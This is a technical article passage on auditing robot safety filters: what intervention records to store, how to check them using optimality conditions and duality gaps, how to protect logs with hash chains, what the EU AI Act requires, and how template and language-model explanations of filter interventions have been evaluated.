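| Constraint and inference method | Obstacles discovered | Average collisions | Average false obstacles | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier, optimality conditions | 90% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.001 |
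| Barrier, matching the action | 80% | 0.4 | 7.4 | 1.497 |
| Plain distance limit, optimality conditions | 19% | 5.6 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Plain distance limit, matching the action | 0% | 6.7 | 0 | – |

The barrier made a large difference because it binds before the robot reaches the obstacle. With a plain distance limit, the first robot often reacted only after its partner had collided, so the information came too late. The matching method was limited to 100 iterations per inference so that it could run in real time, and it might have done better with more.

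In hardware tests, a rope connected two four-legged robots, and only the rear one knew where the obstacles were. The front robot inferred their positions from the rear robot's corrections. It did this early enough to avoid a round obstacle in one test and to pass through a gap between two walls in another.

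## What to record so that an auditor can check it

A filter normally overwrites its quadratic program at the next control step, often a hundredth of a second later. An auditor can investigate an intervention later only if the software saved the necessary numbers, which together make up an intervention record.

### The intervention record

The table shows a completed record for the robot near the wall and the person. The wall is 3 metres away, the minimum distance is 1 metre, and the rate setting α is 0.5 per second.

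| Field | Value for the robot | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Time and step number | 12.04 s, step 1,204 | when the intervention happened, and that no step is missing |
| State estimate | wall at 3 m, position of the person | what the filter took the situation to be |
| Proposed action u0 | (2, 1) m/s | what the controller asked for |
| Filtered action u* | (1, 0.5) m/s | what the filter sent to the motors |
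| Weights H | identity | what "closest" meant |
| Rows A and limits b | u_x ≤ 1, u_x + u_y ≤ 1.5, u_y ≤ 2 | which actions the program allowed |
| Row names, units and sources | wall, person, side speed; m/s; wall limit = α × (distance − 1 m) | which requirement each row stood for |
| Slacks | 0, 0, 1.5 | how much room each row left |
| Multipliers | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | which rows account for the correction |
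| Relaxations | none | that the filter did not trade safety for a smaller correction |
| Solver status and residuals | solved, largest error 0 | that the action came from the program and not from a fallback |
| Versions | filter software, settings file, motion model | which code and settings to use when rebuilding the rows |

Some of these fields are redundant. An auditor can calculate the slacks from A, b and u*, and could find a set of multipliers by solving the program again. Storing the multipliers is still useful because it lets the auditor do the check without a solver. When several sets of multipliers fit the same action, the stored set also shows which one the original explanation used.

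Other filters need more fields. A filter that relaxes rows should record the penalty on each relaxation. If no allowed action existed, the record should include a certificate of infeasibility and the backup controller's rule. A predictive filter has to record the future time each row applies to, and a filter that merges several barriers should record each barrier's value.

### Checking the action by arithmetic

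The auditor puts the recorded numbers into the four optimality conditions:

1. The left sides of the rows are 1, 1.5 and 0.5, and none exceeds its limit.
2. The multipliers are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and none is negative.
3. The correction plus the weighted rows is (−1, −0.5) + 0.5(1, 0) + 0.5(1, 1) = (0, 0).
4. Every row has either zero slack or a zero multiplier.

The record passes, so (1, 0.5) is the closest allowed action to (2, 1).

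An auditor who checks only that the action was safe can miss a correction that was larger than necessary. Goel simulated a vehicle passing two obstacles, using a shortcut that treats every violated constraint as binding. For part of the run, the shortcut's action satisfied both obstacle constraints, but one multiplier was negative, so a smaller correction would have been enough.

Real solvers stop when their errors are small rather than zero. Goel compared the filter's exact method with a standard solver at the same states, and the two filtered actions differed by up to about 10⁻⁷. An auditor therefore needs to know how much a small error matters.

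The duality gap answers this. Take any list of non-negative multipliers λ and calculate

D(λ) = λᵀ(Au0 − b) − ½λᵀAH⁻¹Aᵀλ.

This is the smallest value that the objective plus λᵀ(Au − b) can take over all actions u, allowed or not. For an allowed action, the added term is zero or negative, so D(λ) can never exceed the true minimum of the filter's objective. The objective value of a recorded action û, if that action is allowed, can never be below the minimum. The gap between these two numbers therefore limits the error in the objective. It also limits the distance from the exact solution u*:

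(û − u*)ᵀH(û − u*) ≤ 2 × gap.

Suppose the robot's record contains the action (1, 0.49) with the same multipliers. The objective value is 0.63005 and D is 0.625, so the gap is 0.00505. The recorded velocity is then at most √0.0101, or about 0.1 metres per second, from the exact solution. The real distance is 0.01 metres per second, so the bound is correct but loose. The gap would have to be 5 × 10⁻⁷ or less to guarantee an error of at most 1 millimetre per second.

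An auditor can also find where the error comes from, because the gap is the sum of two parts:

½(û − v)ᵀH(û − v) + λᵀ(b − Aû), where v = u0 − H⁻¹Aᵀλ.

The first part of the gap is zero when the forces balance, and the second is zero when no row has both a nonzero slack and a nonzero multiplier. Here the two parts are 0.00005 and 0.005. Almost all of the gap comes from the person row, where a multiplier of 0.5 times a slack of 0.01 gives 0.005.

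The bound holds only if the recorded action is allowed. The action (1.001, 0.5) slightly exceeds the wall limit and gives a gap of about −0.001, which is impossible for an allowed action. Incorrect multipliers are less of a problem because any non-negative multipliers give a valid lower bound. They can make a good action fail the check, but they can't make a bad one pass.

### What a passed check proves

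A passed check proves that the filtered action follows from u0, H, A and b, but not that A and b were right.

Suppose a faulty settings file had set α to 0.6 instead of 0.5. The wall limit would have been 1.2, and the filter would have sent (1.2, 0.3), with multipliers of 0.1 for the wall and 0.7 for the person. All four conditions would still hold, so the auditor would find the mistake only by recalculating the limit from the recorded distance and the approved setting, which gives 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1. The record therefore needs the state estimate and the source of each row as well as the row itself.

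Neither calculation can reveal a faulty distance reading or a person the cameras missed, so the auditor still needs evidence from outside the filter to detect these errors. To show whether the motors carried out the command, the record would also have to include the velocity measured afterwards.

### Deciding which rows were active

In the worked examples, a slack or multiplier is either zero or clearly not. Solver output is rarely so tidy. An interior-point solver stops while the product of slack and multiplier is still a small positive number, roughly the same for every row. If that number is 10⁻⁶, the robot's record would look like this:

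| Proposal | Row | Slack | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | wall | 0.000002 | 0.5 |
| (2, 1) | side speed | 1.5 | 0.0000007 |
| (2, 0.5) | person | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The first two rows are easy to classify. The third is the weakly active row from the earlier example, whose slack and multiplier should both be exactly zero. Both recorded values are above 0.0001, so an engineer who used that as the cutoff for zero would wrongly conclude from the multiplier that the person was a cause, and from the slack that the robot could have moved faster sideways.

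Other solvers produce different errors. An active-set solver gives a multiplier of exactly zero to every row outside its working list. First-order solvers, which take many quick steps, often do the same for rows that are well within their limits. But engineers commonly let first-order solvers stop at errors of around 10⁻³, compared with around 10⁻⁸ for interior-point solvers. A first-order solver might return a forward speed of 1.001, which gives the wall row a slack of −0.001. A check for slacks within 0.00001 of zero would miss the wall, so a threshold that works for one solver may fail with another.

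A single threshold also fails when rows use different units. If the person row were in millimetres per second, its multiplier would be 0.0005, and a threshold of 0.001 would remove the person from the explanation. The engineer can avoid this by scaling the rows as described earlier, which also divides each slack by √(aᵀH⁻¹a). The scaled slack is the distance from the filtered action to the row's limit, measured with the weights in H. One threshold can then be used for every row.

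A more reliable method uses the solver's output only as a first guess. The engineer picks the rows that seem to bind, then calculates their multipliers and the resulting action with the general formula. If that action satisfies every row and no multiplier is negative, the new numbers are accurate to within rounding error. For the proposal (2, 0.5), choosing the wall and person rows gives multipliers of 1 and 0, which shows that the person row did not contribute. If the chosen rows are linearly dependent, the engineer needs the range of possible values for each multiplier, not a single value.

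### How much data this produces

A filter that stores a limit, a slack and a multiplier for each of 20 rows, at 8 bytes per number, produces 480 bytes per step. At 100 steps a second, that is about 4.1 gigabytes a day. Storing the two coefficients of each row as well brings this to 6.9 gigabytes. The robot-arm filter with 1,358 rows would produce about 280 gigabytes a day at the same rate, even without the coefficients.

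The simplest way to save space is to store only the state estimate and settings, and let the auditor rebuild A and b. This works only if the auditor can run the same version of the software and get the same numbers. Saving a checksum of the original A and b with each step would let the auditor check whether the rebuilt versions match.

Another way is to save a full record whenever the filter corrects an action, relaxes a limit or fails to find a solution, and a short entry for every other step. With two inputs, a short entry containing the step number and the proposed and filtered actions takes 40 bytes, or about 350 megabytes a day if the filter saves one at every step. This is better than storing records only for interventions, which would cut 4.1 gigabytes a day to about 1.3 at the intervention rate of the racing study described earlier. That log would omit steps at which the filter relaxed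 a limit and left the proposal unchanged, and an auditor could not use it to investigate a filter that should have intervened and did not.

### Grouping steps into episodes

One hundred explanations a second are too many to read, so an engineer can group neighbouring interventions into episodes and describe each one by its start and end, the rows that pushed, the longest push from each row and any relaxation. Full records are most useful at the start and end of an episode and wherever the set of binding rows changes. That set rarely changed in the aircraft simulation mentioned earlier.

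The number of episodes depends on the grouping rule. If a filter intervenes at every other step for one second, the log might contain 50 episodes if each episode ends at the first uncorrected step, but only one if the rule ignores gaps shorter than a tenth of a second.

Averages can hide interventions altogether. A filter that pushes a robot left at 0.3 metres per second for one second, then right at the same speed for another, has an average correction of zero. Separate counts for each constraint row don't show which rows acted together. If the wall's row pushed the robot in 600 of 1,000 steps and the person's row also did in 600, they could have acted together in as few as 200 steps or as many as 600.

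### Two rankings of the same constraints

The Texas electricity market shows how much the choice of summary can matter. Potomac Economics, the market's independent monitor, ranks transmission constraints by how often they bind and by congestion rent, which is roughly a constraint's shadow price times the power flowing across it, summed over time. The table shows four constraints from the 2025 real-time rankings in Potomac Economics' *2025 12 Nodal Monthly Report* (2026).

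| Constraint | Intervals in which it bound | Rank | Congestion rent | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton | 20,326 | 1 | at most $50.8 million | not in top ten |
| Vealmoor–Kochtap | 18,930 | 2 | $211.4 million | 1 |
| Twinbu–Hargrove | 11,344 | 8 | $145.0 million | 2 |
| Belcnty–Salsw | at most 9,634 | not in top ten | $94.2 million | 4 |

Only five constraints appear in both the top ten by binding frequency and the top ten by rent. Hamilton bound most often but produced too little rent for the second list, while Belcnty–Salsw appears only in the second. The lists' cut-offs imply that Belcnty–Salsw produced at least 3.9 times as much rent per binding interval as Hamilton.

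The reporting period also matters. In Potomac Economics' *ERCOT Wholesale Electricity Market Monthly Report* (2025), which covers January and February, the costliest constraint was one at Rnksw, with $47.7 million in rent. Most of that came from February, and the constraint was not among the ten that bound most often. By the end of the year, it was no longer in the top ten by rent either.

For a safety filter, the equivalent rankings would order rows by the number of steps at which each had a positive multiplier and by the total length of its pushes. A speed limit that trims every command slightly would rank first by number of steps, while the constraint for avoiding a person who steps in front of the robot twice a day might rank first by total length. The number of steps would help an engineer find an overcautious setting. Total length, or a list of the longest single pushes, would be better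 for finding abrupt interventions.

The two reports also show why each constraint row needs a fixed identifier. The earlier report lists a constraint as "6056__A (LNGSW-CONSW)", and the later one lists "LNGSW-CONSW LINES" with the same January and February figures. A program that matched constraints by name would treat these as different constraints.

### Protecting the log

A log can be wrong because the software recorded the wrong things or because someone changed it afterwards. Amir-Mohammadian and Yousefi Zowj address the first problem in *An Implementation Model for Correct Audit Logging in Cyber-Physical Systems*. They call a log correct if it contains all the information required by a specification and nothing more. Adding the logging code must also leave the original program's behaviour unchanged. They give an algorithm that inserts logging commands into a program, and prove that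 it meets these requirements in a mathematical model of both the software and the physical motion.

Their example is a car travelling at 60 miles per hour when a pedestrian steps into the road. The controller calculates that normal braking will not be enough and brakes hard, and the system logs the event with the speed, time and location. Correctness in their sense depends on the specification, so this log could be correct and still not show which requirement caused the braking. For a safety filter, the specification would have to list the fields of the intervention record. If saving a record delays the next control step, it violates the requirement to leave behaviour unchanged and makes the robot less safe.

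Checking the optimality conditions can catch some later changes to a record. If someone edits the person limit in the robot's record from 1.5 to 2, the person row has a slack of 0.5 and a multiplier of 0.5, so the check fails. But a careful forger can keep the numbers consistent. Changing the proposed action to (1.5, 1) and the wall's multiplier to 0 produces a record that passes all four conditions and shows the person as the only cause of the intervention.

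A hash chain makes this kind of forgery detectable. A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from data, and finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible. Each record includes the hash of the record before it, so if someone changes a record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later hashes, so the operator should regularly send the latest one to an outside party, such as an insurer or a regulator. Storing a 32-byte hash for each of 100 steps a second adds about 280 megabytes a day, while storing one hash a second adds less than 3 megabytes. The chain can show that nobody has changed the records since the outside party received the hash, but not that the records were true when the software wrote them.

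### What the rules require

The EU AI Act, the United Nations rules on data storage for automated driving and the IEEE 7001 transparency standard all deal with records or explanations, but none requires constraint-level data such as slacks and multipliers.

The AI Act's logging rule, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and to monitor the system after sale and in operation. The rule specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including the period of each use and the people who verified the results. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* also notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. An intervention by a safety filter would probably count as a relevant event,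 but a log that gave only its time and a short description could plausibly comply.

Under Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. For the filter with 20 rows, six months of the full limits, slacks and multipliers would take about 760 gigabytes.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. The regulation also moved machinery, which includes many industrial robots, out of the Act's full high-risk regime. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements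 to the EU's machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

It is less clear which safety filters the Act covers. They fit the amended definition of a safety function well, since it covers systems intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. But a filter must also count as AI, which the Act defines partly by the ability to infer outputs from inputs. A filter with a learned barrier is more likely to qualify than one whose constraint rows an engineer wrote by hand. The new regulation's list of codes for the bodies that assess compliance includes AI systems "based on search and optimisation", so using a solver does not by itself exclude a filter.

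Technical standards may eventually specify in more detail what logs must contain. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reports that current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. If a filter were logged this way, an auditor would have the proposed and filtered actions but not the rows that connect them.

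The Act is less relevant to explaining individual interventions. The 2026 regulation lets the EU's AI Office order operators under its direct supervision to provide access to their AI systems and related explanations. An operator with stored intervention records could answer such an order much more easily than one with only a list of commands.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires vehicles to store events such as activation, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres and the suppression of driver input. An investigator could tell from these records that the system had overridden the driver, but not which limit was binding. IEEE 7001 is a voluntary standard that defines levels of transparency for different groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. It applies to autonomous systems in general, so a designer who wants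 investigators to be able to check a filter's optimality conditions has to specify the necessary fields separately.

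## From record to sentence, and whether it helps people

An intervention record lets an auditor check a correction, but an operator standing next to the robot needs a sentence that explains it. To write one, an engineer or a program must choose which rows to mention, give them names and units, pick verbs that the evidence supports, and add the time and the uncertainty.

### Writing the sentence

For the robot near the wall and the person, the rows for both have positive multipliers, so the sentence should name both. It can leave out the side-speed limit unless someone asks. If several identical rows represent the same wall, the sentence need only mention that wall once.

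Each row then needs a name and a unit, so that u_x ≤ 1 becomes "the wall limit, 1 metre per second forwards". The sentence should leave out the multiplier, because its size depends on the row's units and most operators can't interpret a value of 0.5.

The verb needs the most care, because similar phrases require very different evidence:

| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "was at its limit" | zero slack |
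| "contributed to the correction" | a positive multiplier in every valid set |
| "without this limit, the robot would have moved at…" | a re-solve without the row |
| "was enough to produce the correction" | the same action when the filter enforces only this row |
| "exceeded the limit by…" | a positive relaxation |
| "prevented a collision" | a simulation or other evidence from outside the filter |

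"Because of the wall" could express several of these claims, and many listeners would probably take it to mean the robot was about to hit the wall.

The last step is to add the time and the uncertainty. The wall limit depends on a measured distance of 3 metres, and an engineer can work out how wrong that measurement could be before the explanation changes. With the rate setting α at 0.5 per second, both rows have positive multipliers between 2 and 3.5 metres. Below 2 metres only the wall would matter, and above 3.5 metres only the person would. An error of 10 centimetres would change the wall limit by 0.05 metres per second, but the sentence would still name the right limits.

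A good explanation for this intervention is: "At 12.04 s, the filter reduced the forward speed from 2 to 1 m/s and the sideways speed from 1 to 0.5 m/s. The wall limit (1 m/s forwards, at a measured distance of 3 m) and the person limit (1.5 m/s, forwards and sideways combined) together determined the new speeds."

The following sentences are shorter, but the record does not support them:

| Bad sentence | Problem |
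|---|---|
| "The robot slowed down to avoid hitting the wall." | The record contains no prediction of a collision. |
| "The person was walking towards the robot." | The record contains the person's position but not their direction of travel. |

### Sentences for the doorway and for relaxed rows

When the program includes the doorway row, "The doorway limit slowed the robot" and "The wall and person limits slowed the robot" are both incomplete, and "No limit was responsible" is false.

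A good sentence would be "Either the doorway limit, or the wall and person limits together, would have been enough to produce this correction." A program can write this from the minimal sufficient sets by putting "and" between the rows in a set and "or" between the sets. For the faster proposal (2.2, 1), both sets include the wall, so the sentence can be shortened to "The wall limit, together with either the person limit or the doorway limit, produced this correction."

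For a relaxed row, the sentence has to state the violation. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the controller proposed 2 metres per second, the wall limit was 1, and a quadratic penalty led the filter to choose 1.1. A good explanation is: "The filter reduced the speed from 2 to 1.1 m/s, which is still 0.1 m/s above the wall limit. Its settings allow it to exceed this limit at a penalty." The sentence "The wall limit held the robot to 1.1 m/s" omits the violation, and "The robot could not stay within the wall limit" is false.

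The program also needs a sentence for steps at which the robot breaks a relaxed limit but the correction is zero.

### Templates and language models

The simplest way to produce these sentences is with a template, a fixed text with gaps that a program fills from the record. Every phrase then corresponds to a field or a test result. An engineer can write one template for each kind of case, such as a single cause, several sufficient sets, a relaxed row or a backup controller, and check each template against known examples.

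Templates read stiffly and can't answer follow-up questions that nobody planned for. They also fail in cases their author overlooked. For example, a template written for rows with unique multipliers would print a misleading sentence about the doorway every time the robot passed it.

A language model can answer questions in the operator's own terms, but it can also add plausible reasons not in the record. Software can compare every number and row name in the model's answer with the record and reject any that don't match. This would catch a wrong speed limit, but not an invented statement that the person was walking towards the robot. It is safer to show the template's sentence first and let the model answer questions about it.

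### Giving a language model the solver's results

*OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to answer questions about optimisation models, such as production plans. The language model runs code instead of calculating the answers itself. For most questions, it picks one of four functions that the developers wrote in advance. One looks up values, one finds the smallest change that would make an impossible problem solvable, one fetches dual variables, and one changes an input and solves the problem again. For "why not" questions, the language model writes code that adds a constraint and solves the problem again.

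The developers tested the system on 172 questions about 24 optimisation models. With OpenAI's o3 or GPT-4.1, it correctly answered 94.4% of the sensitivity questions, which require dual variables. When the developers had the models write all the code instead of using prepared functions, both scored 0% on these questions. Newer models would probably do better, but there is little reason to have a language model write code for a lookup that ordinary software can do reliably.

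For every type of question except "why not", an answer counted as correct if the model chose the right function and inputs. The automatic score did not check the final wording. Chen and colleagues report that they saw no invented content when the function call was right, but one of their examples comes close to it. A manager asks why a plan includes two recycling centres instead of one. The solver finds that no plan with one centre meets all the requirements, and the answer adds that a single centre "might not have sufficient capacity". That is a reasonable guess, but the solver's result shows only that some set of requirements conflicts. To name capacity as the reason, the system would have to find a smallest conflicting subset and check that it includes a capacity limit.

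Another sample answer describes a dual variable as "a rise in profit by an impressive 191.20 units". A more careful description would be a gain of 191.20 units per extra unit of overtime capacity, valid only for small increases.

In *Decision Information Meets Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2025) instead give the model the old and new code, the old and new results, and a number for how much the program changed. They get this number by representing each program as a network of variables and constraints and counting the edits that turn one network into the other. The prompt contains no multipliers or slacks.

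The paper's main example is an airline that has to carry 10,000 passengers. A large aircraft carries 500 at a cost of $10,000, and a small one carries 200 at a cost of $5,000. The cheapest plan uses 20 large aircraft and costs $200,000. A user then limits the airline to 15 large and 30 small aircraft, which raises the cost to $215,000.

The model's explanation attributes the increase to both limits, but only the limit on large aircraft mattered. The cheapest new plans use 13 or 15 small aircraft, far below the limit of 30, and removing that limit would not change the cost. Solving again without each limit in turn would have exposed the mistake. The explanation also suggests that the airline may have introduced the limits for reasons such as "maintenance availability or cost considerations", which are not in the question. It rates the effect as about 8 out of 10, although the cost rose by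 only 7.5%. The number of edits can't justify that rating, because adding only the limit on small aircraft would also have changed the network but not the cost.

Zhang and colleagues report that their system reached the correct optimal value for up to 95.3% of 300 questions. After they removed cases with wrong solutions, another language model and human experts gave the system's explanations overall scores between 9.3 and 9.5 out of 10. The automatic grader received the question and the competing explanations but not the solver's output, so it could judge clarity and apparent depth but not check the reasons against the results. Such high scores are weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

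### Combining multipliers with other evidence

The most detailed test of explanations based partly on multipliers is *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (May 2026), by Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif. Their system explains the actions of predictive controllers with three kinds of evidence:

- *Multipliers* show which constraints bind in the controller's plan.
- *A physics graph* records which quantities raise or lower which others. For example, sunlight raises the temperature in a greenhouse and ventilation lowers it.
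- *Causal discovery* searches months of past data for delayed effects, such as a drop in outdoor temperature that leads to heating two hours later.

The system considers five types of reason in a fixed order: a safety constraint, a lack of workable alternatives, a predicted violation, lower cost and a match with past behaviour. For hard constraints, it tests the safety explanation by removing the constraint with the largest multiplier relative to a threshold and solving the problem again. If the action changes and the new plan breaks the removed limit, the system accepts that constraint as the cause. Otherwise it moves to the next type of reason. The language model GPT-4o then writes the explanation.

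The test covered 176 scenarios from a simulated greenhouse, a building's energy system and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem in chemical engineering. The main score, answer correctness, measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely an explanation matches a human annotator's reference answer in meaning and facts. The comparison methods included LIME, which changes a model's inputs slightly to estimate which ones matter.

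| Method | Greenhouse | Building | Chemical process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.478 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Without the physics graph | 0.302 | 0.201 | 0.393 |
| Without causal discovery | 0.324 | 0.216 | 0.415 |
| Without multipliers | 0.325 | 0.258 | 0.391 |
| Multipliers only | 0.265 | 0.192 | 0.389 |
| LIME | 0.311 | 0.225 | 0.356 |
| Full system, tuned thresholds | – | 0.894 | 0.880 |

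The full system beat LIME in all three cases, while multipliers alone did worse than LIME in two of them. The greenhouse is a poor test of how much multipliers explain on their own, because its controller keeps temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide within comfortable ranges through smooth penalties in the objective, so these limits have no multipliers. The system instead removes the penalties one at a time and checks whether the plan then leaves the comfortable range.

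The last row of the table is more informative. Multipliers from a real solver are rarely exactly zero, so the system needs a threshold for each type of constraint. Tuning these thresholds more than doubled the scores for the building and the chemical process, a much larger effect than removing any of the three kinds of evidence. The tuned values ranged from 10⁻⁶ for the building's temperature limits to 10⁻⁸ for pressure in the chemical process, as expected, since multipliers depend on units. The building's score also improved, to 0.849, when it used the thresholds tuned for the chemical process. The full system therefore scored low on the building and the chemical process before tuning mostly because its settings were carried over from the greenhouse, where the important limits had no multipliers.

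The results also don't support the paper's claim that every kind of evidence is essential. The claim held in the greenhouse and the building, but in the chemical process the score rose slightly without causal discovery, and removing either of the other two lowered it by less than 0.02.

### What the other scores measured

The paper also reports a "faithfulness" score, which is the share of statements that the current readings or the multipliers support. The full system scored 0.312 for the greenhouse, 0.092 for the chemical process and 0 for the building. The score does not measure whether an explanation names what determined the action. An explanation that repeats the thermometer reading scores well, while one that correctly names a temperature limit three hours ahead may score badly. Invented statements also lower the score, so a low score is still a reason to check for them.

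Naagarajan and colleagues compared a template with several language models on 67 greenhouse scenarios, giving each the same evidence. They measured how often the first factor in the explanation was correct and what share of the first three factors were.

| Wording | First factor correct | First three factors correct |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.710 | 0.886 |
| GPT-3.5, with examples | 0.866 | 0.582 |
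| GPT-4o, with examples | 0.896 | 0.612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.836 | 0.612 |

The template includes fewer wrong factors overall than the language models. Its reported score for putting a correct factor first is lower than theirs, but that score, 0.710, is probably an error. The first factor is either right or wrong in each scenario, so the average determines the standard deviation. The paper gives the template a standard deviation of 0.286, which corresponds to 61 correct answers out of 67, or 0.910. The template's recall and F1 score, two related measures in the same table, also match 0.910. If that is the right figure, the template did slightly better than GPT-4o on the first factor and much better on the first three.

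One sample explanation shows why constraints need accurate names. In it, the system reports that heating kept the greenhouse above a "minimum safety constraint (18°C)". According to the paper's description of the controller, the safety limit is 14°C, and 18°C is the bottom of the comfortable range. Without heating, the temperature would have fallen to 17.5°C, still 3.5 degrees above the safety limit. The prediction may be right, but the wrong name would give an operator a false impression of the danger.

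Removing a single constraint can also miss overdetermined cases like the doorway. The action would stay the same, so the system would reject the safety explanation and move on to another type of reason. Naagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that redundant constraints can make multipliers non-unique, and suggest repeating the classification and taking a majority vote. Voting could make the answer more stable, but it wouldn't show that either of two sets was sufficient on its own.

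The paper also reports that the system sometimes describes a preventive action as a reaction to current conditions, at a rate of up to 45% in the greenhouse. This is a serious mistake for a predictive controller, because the operator would look for a problem in the current readings and not find one.

Four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists also rated the explanations on a five-point scale. The averages were 3.43 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy, 3.21 for trust and 3.08 for usefulness. Agreement between the raters was low, at 0.26 for clarity and 0.12 for accuracy, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters were more consistent in direct comparisons with LIME, preferring the system's explanations 68% of the time for identifying the root cause and 62% for usefulness in a control room. These results suggest the explanations were better than the alternatives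 but not especially good. Naagarajan and colleagues did not test whether the explanations improve operators' decisions, and leave that to future work.

### People whose actions are filtered

Several recent studies look at people who share control with a safety filter, but most test the filter, not an explanation of it. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) asked ten people in virtual reality to steer a robot arm and put three cubes in a basket without hitting obstacles. The arm's software either ignored the obstacles, penalised getting close to them, or enforced a barrier constraint. Participants tried each version with and without assistance that blended their commands with the robot's suggestions.

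Some participants preferred the version with neither obstacle avoidance nor assistance, while others preferred the barrier filter with assistance. The filter with assistance had the highest average score for workload and usability combined, but no two of the six versions differed significantly. Guler and colleagues suggest that people liked either the predictability of plain control or the consistent guidance of the filter. The participants saw no explanations, and the filter could not have provided a multiplier for each obstacle because it merges all the obstacles into one constraint.

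The car-racing study by Oh and colleagues gives stronger evidence about how corrections feel. One group drove with a filter that made small, early corrections, and another with a filter that took over completely at the last moment. The early filter intervened for more of the driving time (30.3% against 19.7%) but changed the driver's input much less on average (0.184 against 0.305). Drivers with the early filter reported a significantly stronger sense of control. How often a filter intervenes is therefore a poor measure of how intrusive it feels.

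Both groups saw the arrows on the screen, so the comparison cannot show whether the arrows helped. The questionnaire included statements about understanding, such as "Sometimes, I couldn't figure out why the AI Assistant was taking actions." Responses to these statements measure whether drivers felt they understood the filter, not whether they could give the right reason for its actions.

An operator can also feel a correction. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (Zhang and Tron, 2026) describes a drone that always follows the operator's command, even when a safety filter would have changed it. The filter's correction is applied as a force on the operator's hand. The operator feels the total correction immediately, but not the separate pushes. In the earlier example of a robot in a corner between two walls, the operator would feel a single force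 straight backwards.

Zhang and Tron let the operator replay a flight and mark where the force should have been stronger or weaker. Their software then adjusts the filter's rate settings to match. In a simulated flight, this reduced the mean squared difference between the actual and preferred forces by 23%. In a demonstration with a real drone, the force became stronger near one obstacle, weaker near another and disappeared near a third. The paper includes no study with participants, and Zhang and Tron list one as future work. Such a study should check what people infer when they feel no force, since an operator who had switched off the warning for an obstacle might later assume that the obstacle was far away.

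Some evidence suggests that information about the robot helps people work with it. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) reports a study in which 25 people used a robot arm that guessed which object they wanted. Visual or spoken feedback about the robot's guess improved the match between the person's goal and the robot's, and reduced the need for corrections. But this feedback was about the goal, and a person who knows which object the robot is reaching for may still not know why it stopped short.

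### Testing whether an explanation helps

None of these four studies gave people explanations based on multipliers. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* did, but it collected ratings and did not test what people understood. These five studies therefore provide no evidence that multiplier-based explanations help people understand a filter, notice its errors or trust it to the right degree.

An experiment could test all three using the example of the robot near the wall and the person. One group would see only the correction, another would see a sentence generated from a template, and a third would see a language model's version of that sentence.

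To test understanding, the experimenter could ask participants what the robot would do with the same proposal if the wall were 5 metres away. Only the person limit would then matter, so the robot would move forwards faster and sideways more slowly. Participants would not need to calculate the exact speeds.

A study could test error detection by including some explanations that wrongly give the side-speed limit, which had no effect, as the reason for the intervention. Participants would try to spot these, ideally by checking the explanations against the slacks. Comparing results for the template's and the language model's explanations would show whether fluent wording makes a false reason harder to notice.

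Testing for over-trust requires a case where the explanation is correct but the filter is wrong. The earlier example of a sensor that places the wall at 3 metres instead of 2 would work, as long as participants can see the wall. A participant who reads the explanation critically should notice the wrong distance and stop the robot. If participants who saw the explanation stopped the robot less often than those who saw only the correction, the explanation would have made the system less safe.
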